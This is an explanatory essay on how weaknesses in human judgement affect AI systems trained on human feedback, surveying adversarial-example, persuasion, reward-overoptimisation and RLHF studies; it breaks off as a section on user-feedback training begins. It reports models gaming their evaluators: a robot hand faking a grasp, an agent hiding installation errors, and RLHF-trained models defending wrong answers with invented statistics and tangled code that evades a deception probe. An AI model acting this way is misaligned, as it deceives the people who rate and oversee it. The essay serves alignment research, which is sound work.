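# Insecure human abilities in AI systems that learn from people, and careful questioning as a remedy

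## What it means for a human ability to be insecure

An AI system that learns from people depends on human abilities, such as seeing what happened in a video, judging whether an argument holds, foreseeing where a plan leads, or reporting which of two outcomes one prefers. These abilities work most of the time, but they may still fail on inputs that a strong optimiser would choose. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, drew this distinction in his writing on what he calls security amplification.

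### Reliability and security

Reliability is the probability that a person correctly judges an input drawn at random from the mix they normally meet. Security is how hard it is to find an input on which the ability fails badly. Christiano uses "fails badly" to mean, roughly, that the judge does nothing like what we want. He considered measuring the share of bad inputs instead, but preferred the difficulty of finding one because a bad input that takes exponentially long to find will not turn up in practice. He acknowledges that difficulty is not a single number, since an input can be easy to find with one kind of search and out of reach for another.

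The two measures can diverge widely. Suppose a reader checks messages that differ in 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the tone is formal or whether a statistic is included. That makes 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible messages. The reader judges all but one correctly, and that one wins approval for a false claim. If all the messages are equally common, the reader's reliability is above 99.9999 percent.

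Suppose two programs search for the bad message. The first receives only whether the reader fell for the claim, and it needs about half a million tries on average. The second receives an approval score that rises a little with each feature that matches the bad combination. It flips one feature at a time, keeps every change that raises the score, and finds the message in 20 flips. Adding a twenty-first feature doubles the first program's work but adds only one flip to the second's. The reader is equally reliable in both cases but has almost no security against the second program.

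Repeating a judgement can make it more reliable but does little to make it more secure. If a reader misjudges a given message one time in ten through independent lapses of attention, a majority vote over three readings reduces the error rate to 2.8 percent. The vote is still always wrong on a message that fools the reader every time. Collecting more ratings per item, a common remedy for noisy judgement, therefore doesn't correct the errors on inputs that consistently fool people.

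Security also depends on who is looking for weaknesses. Christiano counts people as fairly secure because other people cannot reliably exploit them. Against machines, he wants protection only from adversaries no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce, since a much smarter one would always find some way in. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on AI safety, doubted that this restriction makes the problem easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computational system, which were to prove it safe or to find its weaknesses before an attacker does. A proof would need a formal definition of "no smarter than the best AI", which nobody has. A red team, a group that attacks a system to expose its weaknesses, finds the ones suited to its own talents, and an adversary with different talents may find others. Dai added that the human judge who tells the red team what counts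 as a catastrophe will fail to recognise some catastrophes.

### How a judgement can break

Christiano describes three kinds of weakness, which differ in how much reasoning they involve. The crudest is a phrase that makes the judge fail outright. He uses "not playing solitaire" as a placeholder and makes the case harder by supposing that just thinking of the phrase is enough. A judge who reads it letter by letter might guess the ending and fail before reaching the last word. The judge also can't deliberately avoid the phrase without knowing what it is. Christiano excludes common phrases, because somebody who failed at "one more" would fail constantly and would not have been reliable in the first place. People probably have no weakness this crude, but the example is useful because it removes all questions about reasons and leaves only an input that somebody can find.

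Arguments are harder, because being moved by an argument is often the right response. Christiano worries about arguments that convince a person without giving them any good reason to be convinced and, in the extreme case, arguments that could convince them of almost any position. He suggests that a person has judged an argument wrongly if, once they fully understood how they came to be convinced, they would not think they should have been. For example, most jurors who found a witness credible would change their minds if they learned that the witness's accent was the only reason.

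Christiano points out a gap in this test. An argument might convince someone, convince them again when they review how it convinced them, and keep convincing them at every further level of review. No amount of reflection would then expose it. He cannot think of a plausible example that is also plainly wrong, and he is unsure whether such an argument would count as a trick at all. His doubt is fair, but the definition of a bad failure still depends on what people would endorse after reflection, and reflection is itself a human ability.

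The remaining weakness lies in intuitions that a person cannot examine further. Someone may answer a question within twenty seconds and be unable to explain where the answer came from. Most such answers may be sound while a few are badly wrong. Christiano imagines a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes a person panic and answer irrationally. Framing effects, in which the wording of a question changes the answer, are a milder and more familiar example. An adversary who knew which intuitions were unsound could arrange a decision so that it depended entirely on one of them. Possible defenses are to ask the question in many variants or to treat the reaction as one piece of evidence among several. If an intuition persists despite these defenses, Christiano again finds it unclear on what grounds anyone would call it a flaw. His general remedy for all these weaknesses is to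 split an input into pieces so small that no single judge sees the whole.

### The dispute over human adversarial examples

Machine-learning systems have adversarial examples, inputs that someone has optimised to make a model fail, and they tend to misbehave when conditions differ from those of their training. Dai saw no reason why human values should be exempt from these problems. He had earlier thought of people as having something like software bugs, which surface in rare edge cases. The comparison with machine learning led him to a more pessimistic view, in which people judge sensibly only within a small region of possible inputs, whose edges are hard to define, and judge badly all around it.

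If he is right, a helpful system can do harm by accident. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development cannot keep up, or invent pastimes more compelling than any video game. A system that tries to work out what its users like most would in effect search for things they mistakenly like. A user might also ask for a moral argument and get one that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Deliberate manipulation is a further difficulty because the attacker can measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the new value, while the defender has no agreed way to tell manipulation from useful information.

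Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, thought the analogy weaker than it looks. He argued that people have slow, explicit reasoning and some sense of what they do and do not know, which should let them notice when a situation is strange. He expected quick value judgements to go horribly wrong in unfamiliar surroundings, but did not think it obvious that explicit reasoning would too. He also pointed out that adversarial images fool a network despite being very close to images it handles well, whereas human reasoning has kept working in conditions far from those in which humans evolved.

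Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But he argued that both can err in the same direction, as in motivated thinking, and that a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Feeling confused also does not tell a person what the safe course is. He thought the check was good enough to stop most exploitation by other people, though it failed in the cases of cults and Nazism, and was unlikely to hold under heavier optimisation. He asked whether machine learning offered any precedent for different kinds of systems checking each other. Shah replied that adversarial examples often fool networks of quite different design, so pooling several networks mostly fails to help, though some methods outside deep learning seemed more robust. Shah agreed that persuasive but wrong arguments probably exist, but found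 the case for them less clear than the case for adversarial images.

Christiano accepts the core of the claim, that some inputs lead people to behave badly by the standard of their own considered ideals, and he does not think many people would deny it. He questions what the analogy to a vulnerable classifier adds, since the details of the problem and the available remedies look quite different to him in the human case. He and Dai still disagree about how much work the problem deserves compared with others, a disagreement he calls mild.

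Another participant in the discussion raised an objection that neither side resolved. A classifier fails when its output differs from the true label, but if a person's values are themselves the standard, no input can make them wrong. Dai replied that values make sense only within a limited range of situations, and that nobody should treat a person's near-random reactions outside that range as what the person really wants. He later suggested that values apply to a person's mental picture of a situation, and that in very alien cases the picture itself breaks down. This revision moves part of the problem from valuing to understanding, which experiments can study.

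### Evidence from perception, choice and persuasion

Sight allows the closest comparison with machines, because a method for finding images that cause mistakes already exists. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether alterations that fool many networks at once would also fool people. Because they could not run the search on a brain, they ran it on ten image classifiers, each with an added layer that blurs a picture roughly as the eye does. They looked for small changes that made the classifiers mistake, say, a cat for a dog. Then 38 people saw the pictures for 63 milliseconds each (71 in some sessions), with a burst of high-contrast noise after each one, and pressed one of two buttons to say what they had seen.

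Any smudge makes a briefly flashed picture harder to recognise, so the findings depend heavily on the controls. In one, the researchers turned the alteration upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept the amount of noise the same but broke its alignment with the object. Most participants did worse with the alteration the right way up: 22 of 35 on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on broccoli and cabbage. In another condition, neither available answer was correct. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. In all three groups, people picked the targeted class more often than chance, which a loss of picture quality alone would not explain.

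Given unlimited time, people generally identified the object correctly. This seems to support Shah, though Elsayed and colleagues allow two explanations. Longer viewing may bring in feedback connections in the brain that make people robust. Or people may still be vulnerable, but searching with networks that lack such connections doesn't find the images that would fool people. In that case, people with unlimited time only seem secure because the search is weak.

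Later work let participants look for as long as they wished. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two nearly identical versions of one picture side by side and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. The alterations were also smaller, with no colour value changed by more than 16 on a scale that runs to 255, compared with 32 for most of the flashed pictures. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, choices shifted in the same direction as the networks', by between 3 and 7 percentage points. This is a slight bias, much less serious than mistaking one object for another. Both pictures showed the same object, neither answer contradicted what it was, and under ordinary viewing the object itself still determines what people report.

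How much people and networks agree also depends on the experimental set-up. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, took images from an earlier study that had found such agreement and changed the answer choices. A network had labelled one picture, an orange curve, as a volcano; participants now had to choose among volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp, all of which share that curve. According to Veerabadran and colleagues' summary, the agreement was weak and varied with the choice of images and the design of the test. The image studies therefore show that inputs found by searching on machines can shift human perception a little, though much of that shift depends on people being rushed. The studies did not test values, and the researchers could count mistakes only because the photographs had correct labels, such as "cat".

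Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a program to search for weak points in human choice. They first recorded people playing a simple game under ordinary conditions and trained a neural network to predict each player's next move. They then froze that network and used it as a practice opponent for a second program, the adversary, which learned by trial and error how to bring about the moves the researchers wanted. After this training, they tested the adversary on real people.

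In the first game, players chose repeatedly between two squares and sometimes got a smiley face, worth one cent. The adversary's task was to make them prefer one square, the target, but it had to allot exactly 25 rewards to each. A player indifferent between the squares would pick the target half the time. The 157 players picked it 70 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for the simulated player. The adversary assigned rewards to the target when a player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to see them.

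These players may not have erred. Choosing the square that has been producing rewards is sensible, and the schedule kept them from seeing the evidence that would have corrected them. The experiment is stronger evidence that people can be steered than that they reason badly. For security, it is striking that the adversary needed only records of 484 people playing normally and did not have to practise on anyone. Its tactics also suited people in particular. When Dezfouli and colleagues used it against a standard learning algorithm, the algorithm chose the target square only 55.2 percent of the time, and an adversary trained on that algorithm got the simulated human to choose the target 58.1 percent of the time.

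A second task had a clear standard of error. Over 350 trials, players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared, not how many there were, and it received no information about the individual player's performance. The 139 players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. The effect is modest, but an attacker who knows only how people in general tire or lose focus can evidently cause some additional errors.

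In the last game, which involved trust, a player received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could pass some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the player passed on, and the adversary decided how much to return. When they trained the adversary to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, cut back once the player was investing, and returned nothing in the final round. When they used the same method to train it to even out the two sides' earnings, the gap narrowed. A regularity in how people extend trust can therefore be used for either purpose, and the search for a way to use it requires no malice. The experiment changed how much money people handed over, but it gives no evidence that they cared about different things afterwards. Each unit was worth one cent, so a player had at most a few dollars at stake.

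The evidence on arguments is closer to what Dai feared. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader. Most of the conversations concerned British policy questions, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did. They also beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human.

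Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI replies to human length and speed, the lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. These are correlations between group averages, and Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say whether each claim adds to the effect, whether more claims make it likelier that one of them persuades, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

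The size of the shift does not by itself prove a weakness, because a person can reasonably change their mind after hearing good evidence. The accuracy results are more worrying. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with a feeling of having learned a lot. An automated fact-checker classified the claims as true or false, and its mistakes would push such a correlation towards zero. Even so, the results show a mild, measurable form of Christiano's worry about arguments. If people learned that they had been persuaded by the number of claims, whether or not the claims were true, few would say that they should have been.

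The researchers gave general-purpose models a strategy that earlier research had found effective, supplying information, but did not train them against the participants or search for the worst input. The results are therefore a lower bound on how far a system can sway people through an ability as ordinary as weighing claims, and they do not show how much further an optimiser could go. They bear on Shah's hope only indirectly. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, fast replies may have left people less chance to think of counterarguments. But opinions formed with little thought usually fade sooner, and the AI's effects kept at least as large a share of their strength as the human persuaders' did.

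Both effects had nearly disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to a level they could not distinguish from zero. Views on policy also mix factual beliefs with values, so someone who changes position after hearing three dozen factual claims may hold the same values as before. The experiment on charitable giving comes a little closer to measuring what people care about. AI persuaded people to give Save the Children 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect of either kind of conversation on what they gave. If the first conversation had made people care much more about the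 charity, they should have given more the second time, although the researchers could have missed a difference of a few pence.

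## How learning finds human errors that nobody intended it to find

Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary to steer people. Most systems that learn from people are instead built to produce things like good summaries or working code, and human judgement is used only to measure success. Human errors still shape what these systems learn, because training strengthens whatever people judge to be good, with no separate check on whether they are right.

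### Three routes from an error to a system's behaviour

Suppose people tend to believe an answer more when it sounds confident, whether or not it is right. How this weakness affects a system's behavior depends on what the system learns from people.

An imitator learns to predict what people write or do, so it copies their errors. Language models begin as imitators of internet text, and Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that biases in that text can persist through later training. But imitation alone does not train a system to err more often than people do. If one human text in a million contains a particular mistake, a good imitator will make it in about one output in a million.

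An approval-seeker learns to produce whatever its evaluators, the people who rate its outputs, score highly. If they score confident wrong answers above hesitant right ones, training makes confident wrong answers more common, and may keep doing so long after they have become more common than in any human text. This can happen without the system identifying the answers as wrong or detecting the evaluators' weakness.

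A value-learner tries to infer what people want from their choices and then pursues it. To do this, it needs a response model, which is an assumption about how choices depend on values, beliefs and errors. If the response model omits some kind of error, the learner has to treat that error as a preference. Casper and colleagues give an example in which evaluators always recognise that action A is worth 1. Action B is worth 10, but evaluators notice this only 40 percent of the time and otherwise think it is worthless. When they compare the two, they choose A 60 percent of the time, so a learner that assumes the majority choice is better concludes that people prefer A. More comparisons only strengthen this conclusion. The learner will then choose A even in situations where nobody would overlook B's value.

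Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way to fine-tune language models, combines all three routes. Developers start with an imitator and ask evaluators to compare its outputs. They use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how people would score an output, and then adjust the imitator until it scores well. Casper and colleagues point out that if confidence and correctness go together in the original model's answers, the reward model learns to score confident-sounding answers highly, and the last step reinforces that confidence. When developers collect new comparisons during training, overrated features become more common in the new data and underrated ones disappear, so evaluators may no longer see the alternatives that would have exposed the mistake.

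### Why choosing the best-rated output also selects for error

An evaluator's approval of an output is A = V + E, where V is the output's true value and E is the evaluator's error, which is positive when they overrate it. An output can rank highly because V is high, because E is high, or both. The top-rated outputs therefore tend to have a higher E than the rest, even if the evaluator's errors average zero overall.

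Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the exact split for a simple case. If V and E are independent and normally distributed, the expected true value of an output with approval a is

mean(V) + (a − mean(A)) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

Suppose V and E both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a program picks the best-rated of 1,000 outputs. The winner's approval will be about 4.6 on average, half from value and half from error. The evaluator overrates the winner badly, but the winner is still far better than a random output, whose average value is 0. Choosing from a larger pool would raise the winner's average value further, so errors of this kind make selection less effective but don't make it work against the evaluator.

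The errors of an insecure ability are different because they are rare and large. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is bad, but evaluators wrongly rate it above all the good ones. The best-rated of n independent outputs is then bad whenever at least one of them is bad, which has probability 1 − 0.999^n. That is about 1 percent for 10 outputs, 9.5 percent for 100, 63 percent for 1,000 and over 99.99 percent for 10,000. Nobody has to look for the flaw, because sorting by rating is enough to select the bad output.

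Tests on ordinary outputs would hardly reveal the problem. Developers often judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test cases in which it scores the best answer above the alternatives. An evaluator who errs only on the bad output ranks 99.8 percent of random pairs correctly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticises this measure for treating every departure from the true reward as harmful, when errors differ in how they affect training. For example, overrating a rare output can decide a best-of-n choice, while underrating an output that would never have won has no effect on the choice.

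Each update in reinforcement learning starts from the model the last one produced, so training does not have to find the flawed output again each time. If every round doubles the odds of the flawed output, its share grows from 0.1 percent to about 51 percent in ten rounds.

The 63 percent figure assumes that the outputs are independent and that the flawed one outranks every good one. Real outputs may not be independent, because some prompts allow the flaw and others do not. Suppose only one prompt in ten allows it, and 1 in 100 outputs to those prompts has it. The overall rate is still 1 in 1,000, but the top-ranked of 1,000 outputs is now flawed on about 10 percent of prompts. The average risk is therefore lower, but on the prompts that allow the flaw, the selected output almost always has it. If all 1,000 outputs are identical, the risk stays at 0.1 percent, though selecting among them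 then achieves nothing.

If evaluators overrate different outputs, averaging their scores lowers the ratings of the flawed ones. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), averaging does not remove the errors that evaluators share, and searching for the highest score then amplifies them. Even a small shared error can matter in such a search.

The assumption about rank matters more. Suppose evaluators rate the bad output above 99 percent of the good ones but below the best 1 percent. The chance that it wins peaks at about 3.5 percent, with a pool of roughly 100, and falls to 0.003 percent with 1,000, because a pool that size nearly always contains a good output with a higher rating. In this case, a large enough pool all but removes the error. The danger of selection thus depends less on how often people err than on how highly they rank the bad outputs. *Whether or Where?*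 (2026) proposes measuring this directly by auditing how true utility varies with score rank in a fixed pool of candidates, and using the result to warn when a pool would be too large to be safe.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

So far E has been a given quantity. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives it from a single cause: evaluators often do not see everything a system did. A person rating a software assistant may see only its log, for example. In the paper's model, the evaluator observes o and forms a belief about which sequence of events s produced it. The apparent return of s, written G_obs(s), is the average true return of the sequences the evaluator considers possible, weighted by how likely they seem. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it learns G_obs instead of the true return G and trains the system to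 maximise G_obs.

The overestimation error of a sequence is max(0, G_obs − G) and its underestimation error is max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy, meaning a system's way of choosing actions, with a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also a higher average apparent return.
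- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but also a lower average true return. The system pays a real cost to make its good work visible.

Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has installed graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with a setting that discards error messages. Hiding a failure this way lowers the user's score by 1 more point in this example, though the researchers vary this penalty. If the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or failed to install CUDA and hid it.

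The table gives the average return of each choice in two cases. In the first, the installation succeeds half the time, and an evaluator who sees a drivers-only log thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a hidden failure. In the second, the installation succeeds one time in ten, and the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 90 percent.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | Case 1: true | Case 1: apparent | Case 2: true | Case 2: apparent |
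|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, hiding errors looks best to the evaluator, with an estimated 4.5 points, although logging them is actually better. When an installation fails with its errors hidden, the true return is −5, but the evaluator averages −5 with the 1 point for having stopped and arrives at −2. This overestimate is an example of deceptive inflation. Logging errors would look better only if the evaluator's suspicion exceeded 83 percent.

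Fifty percent is a sensible belief for someone who does not know how the agent behaves. Training makes it wrong, because once the agent always hides its failures, every drivers-only log omits one. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy would not misjudge its average return, but they call that case unrealistic.

Greater suspicion does not solve the problem in general. In the second case the best choice is to stop, but the evaluator takes the resulting log as a sign of a hidden failure. Training therefore favours an installation that will probably fail, because its visible error messages show that the agent is hiding nothing. This overjustification turns a gain of 1 point into an average loss of 2.5. When the probability of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the best policy. The agent hides errors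 if the evaluator is less suspicious, and attempts the installation with its errors visible if the evaluator is more suspicious.

Lang and colleagues prove that, if each state always produces the same observation, at least one of these failures must occur whenever the best-looking policy has a higher average apparent return but a lower average true return than the truly optimal policy. Apparent return minus true return is then greater for the best-looking policy. Because this difference equals a policy's overestimation error minus its underestimation error, the best-looking policy must have more overestimation error than the optimal one, less underestimation error, or both.

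The definition of "deceptive" here requires only that false beliefs increase along with apparent performance, not that the system wishes to deceive. The evaluator in the theory is more competent than a real one, since they compute expected values correctly from their beliefs and tend to choose the option that looks better. The result therefore shows that missing information is enough to cause the problem, even without inattention or bias. Lang and colleagues admit that such an evaluator is unrealistic, and that people facing a complicated system do not form beliefs about every detail of its state. They checked their thresholds by training small agents on simulated choices, and in the CUDA example the behaviour switched exactly where they had predicted. Giving the learner a correct account of what the evaluator believes fixes some of their examples but leaves others ambiguous. Their analysis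 does not cover systems that tell the evaluator what happened, which could change the evaluator's beliefs.

### Whether restraint in optimisation prevents it

A natural reply is that these failures come from optimising too hard, so a developer could reduce them by choosing from 10 outputs instead of 1,000, stopping training early, or penalising the system for departing from the original model.

Gao and colleagues tested how much it helps to limit optimisation, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human evaluators and treating its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. As optimisation increased, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, it followed the formula d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the reward model and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of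 how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), so a developer who knew both constants could stop there.

This supports restraint as a guard against a reward model's errors, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not capture the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want. They could see the decline because they had the gold score. When the evaluators themselves are wrong, their approval keeps rising while true value falls, and nothing in the ratings shows when to stop. Fresh ratings can correct a reward model that mispredicts what people would say, but they cannot correct the people's own consistent errors.

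Stopping early also assumes that light optimisation helps. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows in a small numerical example that it does when errors favour rare, poor outputs. Best-of-n selection first raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. But when the largest error favours an output that is already common, selection lowers the true reward from the start. This could happen with a human habit that the original model has already learned by imitation.

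The penalty for departing from the original model is usually λ times the KL divergence from that model, subtracted from the expected rating. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that training then approximates a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the ratings as evidence. Each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(rating/λ). Suppose the original model produces a flawed output 1 time in 1,000, and evaluators rate it one point above everything else. With λ = 1, its share rises only to 0.27 percent, but with λ = 0.2 it rises to 13 percent, and with λ = 0.1 to 96 percent. A flaw that begins in 30 percent of outputs reaches 54 percent even at λ = 1. The penalty therefore protects against errors that are rare in the original model and moderate in size, but it restrains true improvements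 with the same ratings just as much. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it acted like early stopping and gave no better gold score at a given distance from the original model, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings.

Very large errors can defeat the penalty. Suppose the original model produces some output once in a million times and evaluators overrate it by 1,000 points. A system that produces it once in a thousand times raises its average rating by about 1 point, while diverging from the original model by only 0.006. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not vanishingly rare, some policies achieve arbitrarily high ratings with almost no divergence and no more true value than the original model. If error and value are both light-tailed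 and independent, and value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty increases true value without limit.

People who rate on a fixed scale cannot overrate anything by 1,000 points, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out this failure. Two reward models they examined also looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for inputs with extreme rewards, using the highest-scoring input 1 percent of the time would have raised the reward by only a few hundredths of a point and produced a divergence of more than 13. But their reassuring theorem also requires independence, which they say seems to fail in practice. They conclude that the divergence penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

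Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, find a different weakness in the original model. The penalty keeps a system close to an imitation of trusted people, but the system may still act differently from those people. In a situation unlike any in its training data, a careful imitator cannot rule out actions that the people would never take, so it gives those actions some probability, which a reward-seeking system can amplify. They prove that, after a simple unprecedented event, a nearly reward-maximising policy can stay within a fairly small divergence of an ideal Bayesian imitator. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

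The theorem concerns idealised learners, and Cohen and colleagues considered the systems of 2024 too weak to show the failure in full. When they fine-tuned a language model with such a penalty, the model exploited the imitator's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They propose replacing the base model with an imitator that asks people for help when it is uncertain about what they would do. In theory this avoids the problem, but the exact method requires too much computation to run, and they could not test it.

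## What happened when systems were trained on fallible human judgement

### A robot hand between the camera and the object

One of these failures appeared early, in the work that brought learning from human comparisons to complex tasks. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the score or any written definition of success. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal, and these choices train a reward model. As the agent improves, the program requests more comparisons, favouring the pairs it is most uncertain about. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the evaluator less than an hour, and about 70 hours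 of simulated practice.

Another simulated robot in the project was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the evaluator as if it were holding the object. The evaluator had failed to judge depth from a flat picture taken from a single viewpoint. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate, and OpenAI reports that this solved the particular problem.

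The remedy gave evaluators information they had lacked and left the learning method unchanged. It was possible only because somebody had noticed the trick and understood which cue was missing. OpenAI published no figures on how often the hand did this or how well it grasped afterwards, so the case shows that such exploitation can arise unplanned but gives little evidence of how common it is. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells it among 26 anecdotes of surprising machine behaviour, and argues that large models trained on internet data have not eliminated such failures and can make them worse. Those anecdotes were hand-picked, so they cannot be used to estimate a rate either. To measure one, researchers needed tasks with known answers and evaluators whose mistakes they could count.

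### Wrong answers that became harder to catch

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a language model better at a task or only better at convincing people. In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a short program, which the researchers could check against an average of 34 tests per problem.

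The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on judgements from people who assessed answers and arguments without a time limit, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they first watched how evaluators worked. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between evaluators.

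After the model was trained, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. They saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more when they were right. The table gives the results, and its last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

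| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance. Their errors rose by much more than their approval, so they must also have rejected more correct answers than before. In programming, errors and approval rose by almost the same amount, as one would expect if nearly all the additional errors were faulty programs that evaluators now approved.

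Carelessness does not explain why evaluators got worse. Those doing the reading task used their full three minutes both times, and those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the later ones (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators got worse, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible people did not drive the averages. In the most informative control, Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness. That model did improve at the task, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

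Before RLHF, wrong answers were often easy to spot. An argument might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, or cite irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent and supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations from the text. The faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators who could not follow them relied on running tests. Wrong programs could then pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8 percent of the dataset's own tests, while the program from before RLHF, which evaluators could easily see was wrong, passed 58.3 percent.

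The programming result deserves somewhat less weight than the reading results. Its reward for passing two simple tests directly favours programs that handle only simple cases, and the researchers chose it because it matched a human shortcut. In the reading experiments, the reward models had learned from other people's judgements, and the arguments those models scored highly went on to fool a new group of evaluators, so many people evidently share the weakness.

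Time pressure also matters, as it did with the flashed photographs. Few people could read 5,000 tokens attentively in three minutes, so the experiment measures how well people check a long text in a hurry. The dataset's correct answers came from people who had no time limit. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' time or skill, and they left open how much assistance from other AI systems would help.

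Wen and colleagues tried one way of detecting the problem without relying on evaluators. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. An earlier probe had scored 99.3 percent, where 50 is chance, at picking out flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues adapted and tuned this method, but on their own model it did little better than guessing. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss misleading behaviour that arises by itself.

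The models in this study had about 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones. Later evidence from stronger systems is less direct. The persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues used models that nobody had trained against the participants, and people could still barely tell which conversational partners were making false claims.

### Simulated users and the vulnerable two percent

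Chatbot users judge answers about their own lives, whereas paid evaluators usually judge outputs meant for somebody else. Developers can collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), examined what happens when a developer trains a model on such ratings. Language models played all the users and gave the ratings, following instructions the researchers had written.

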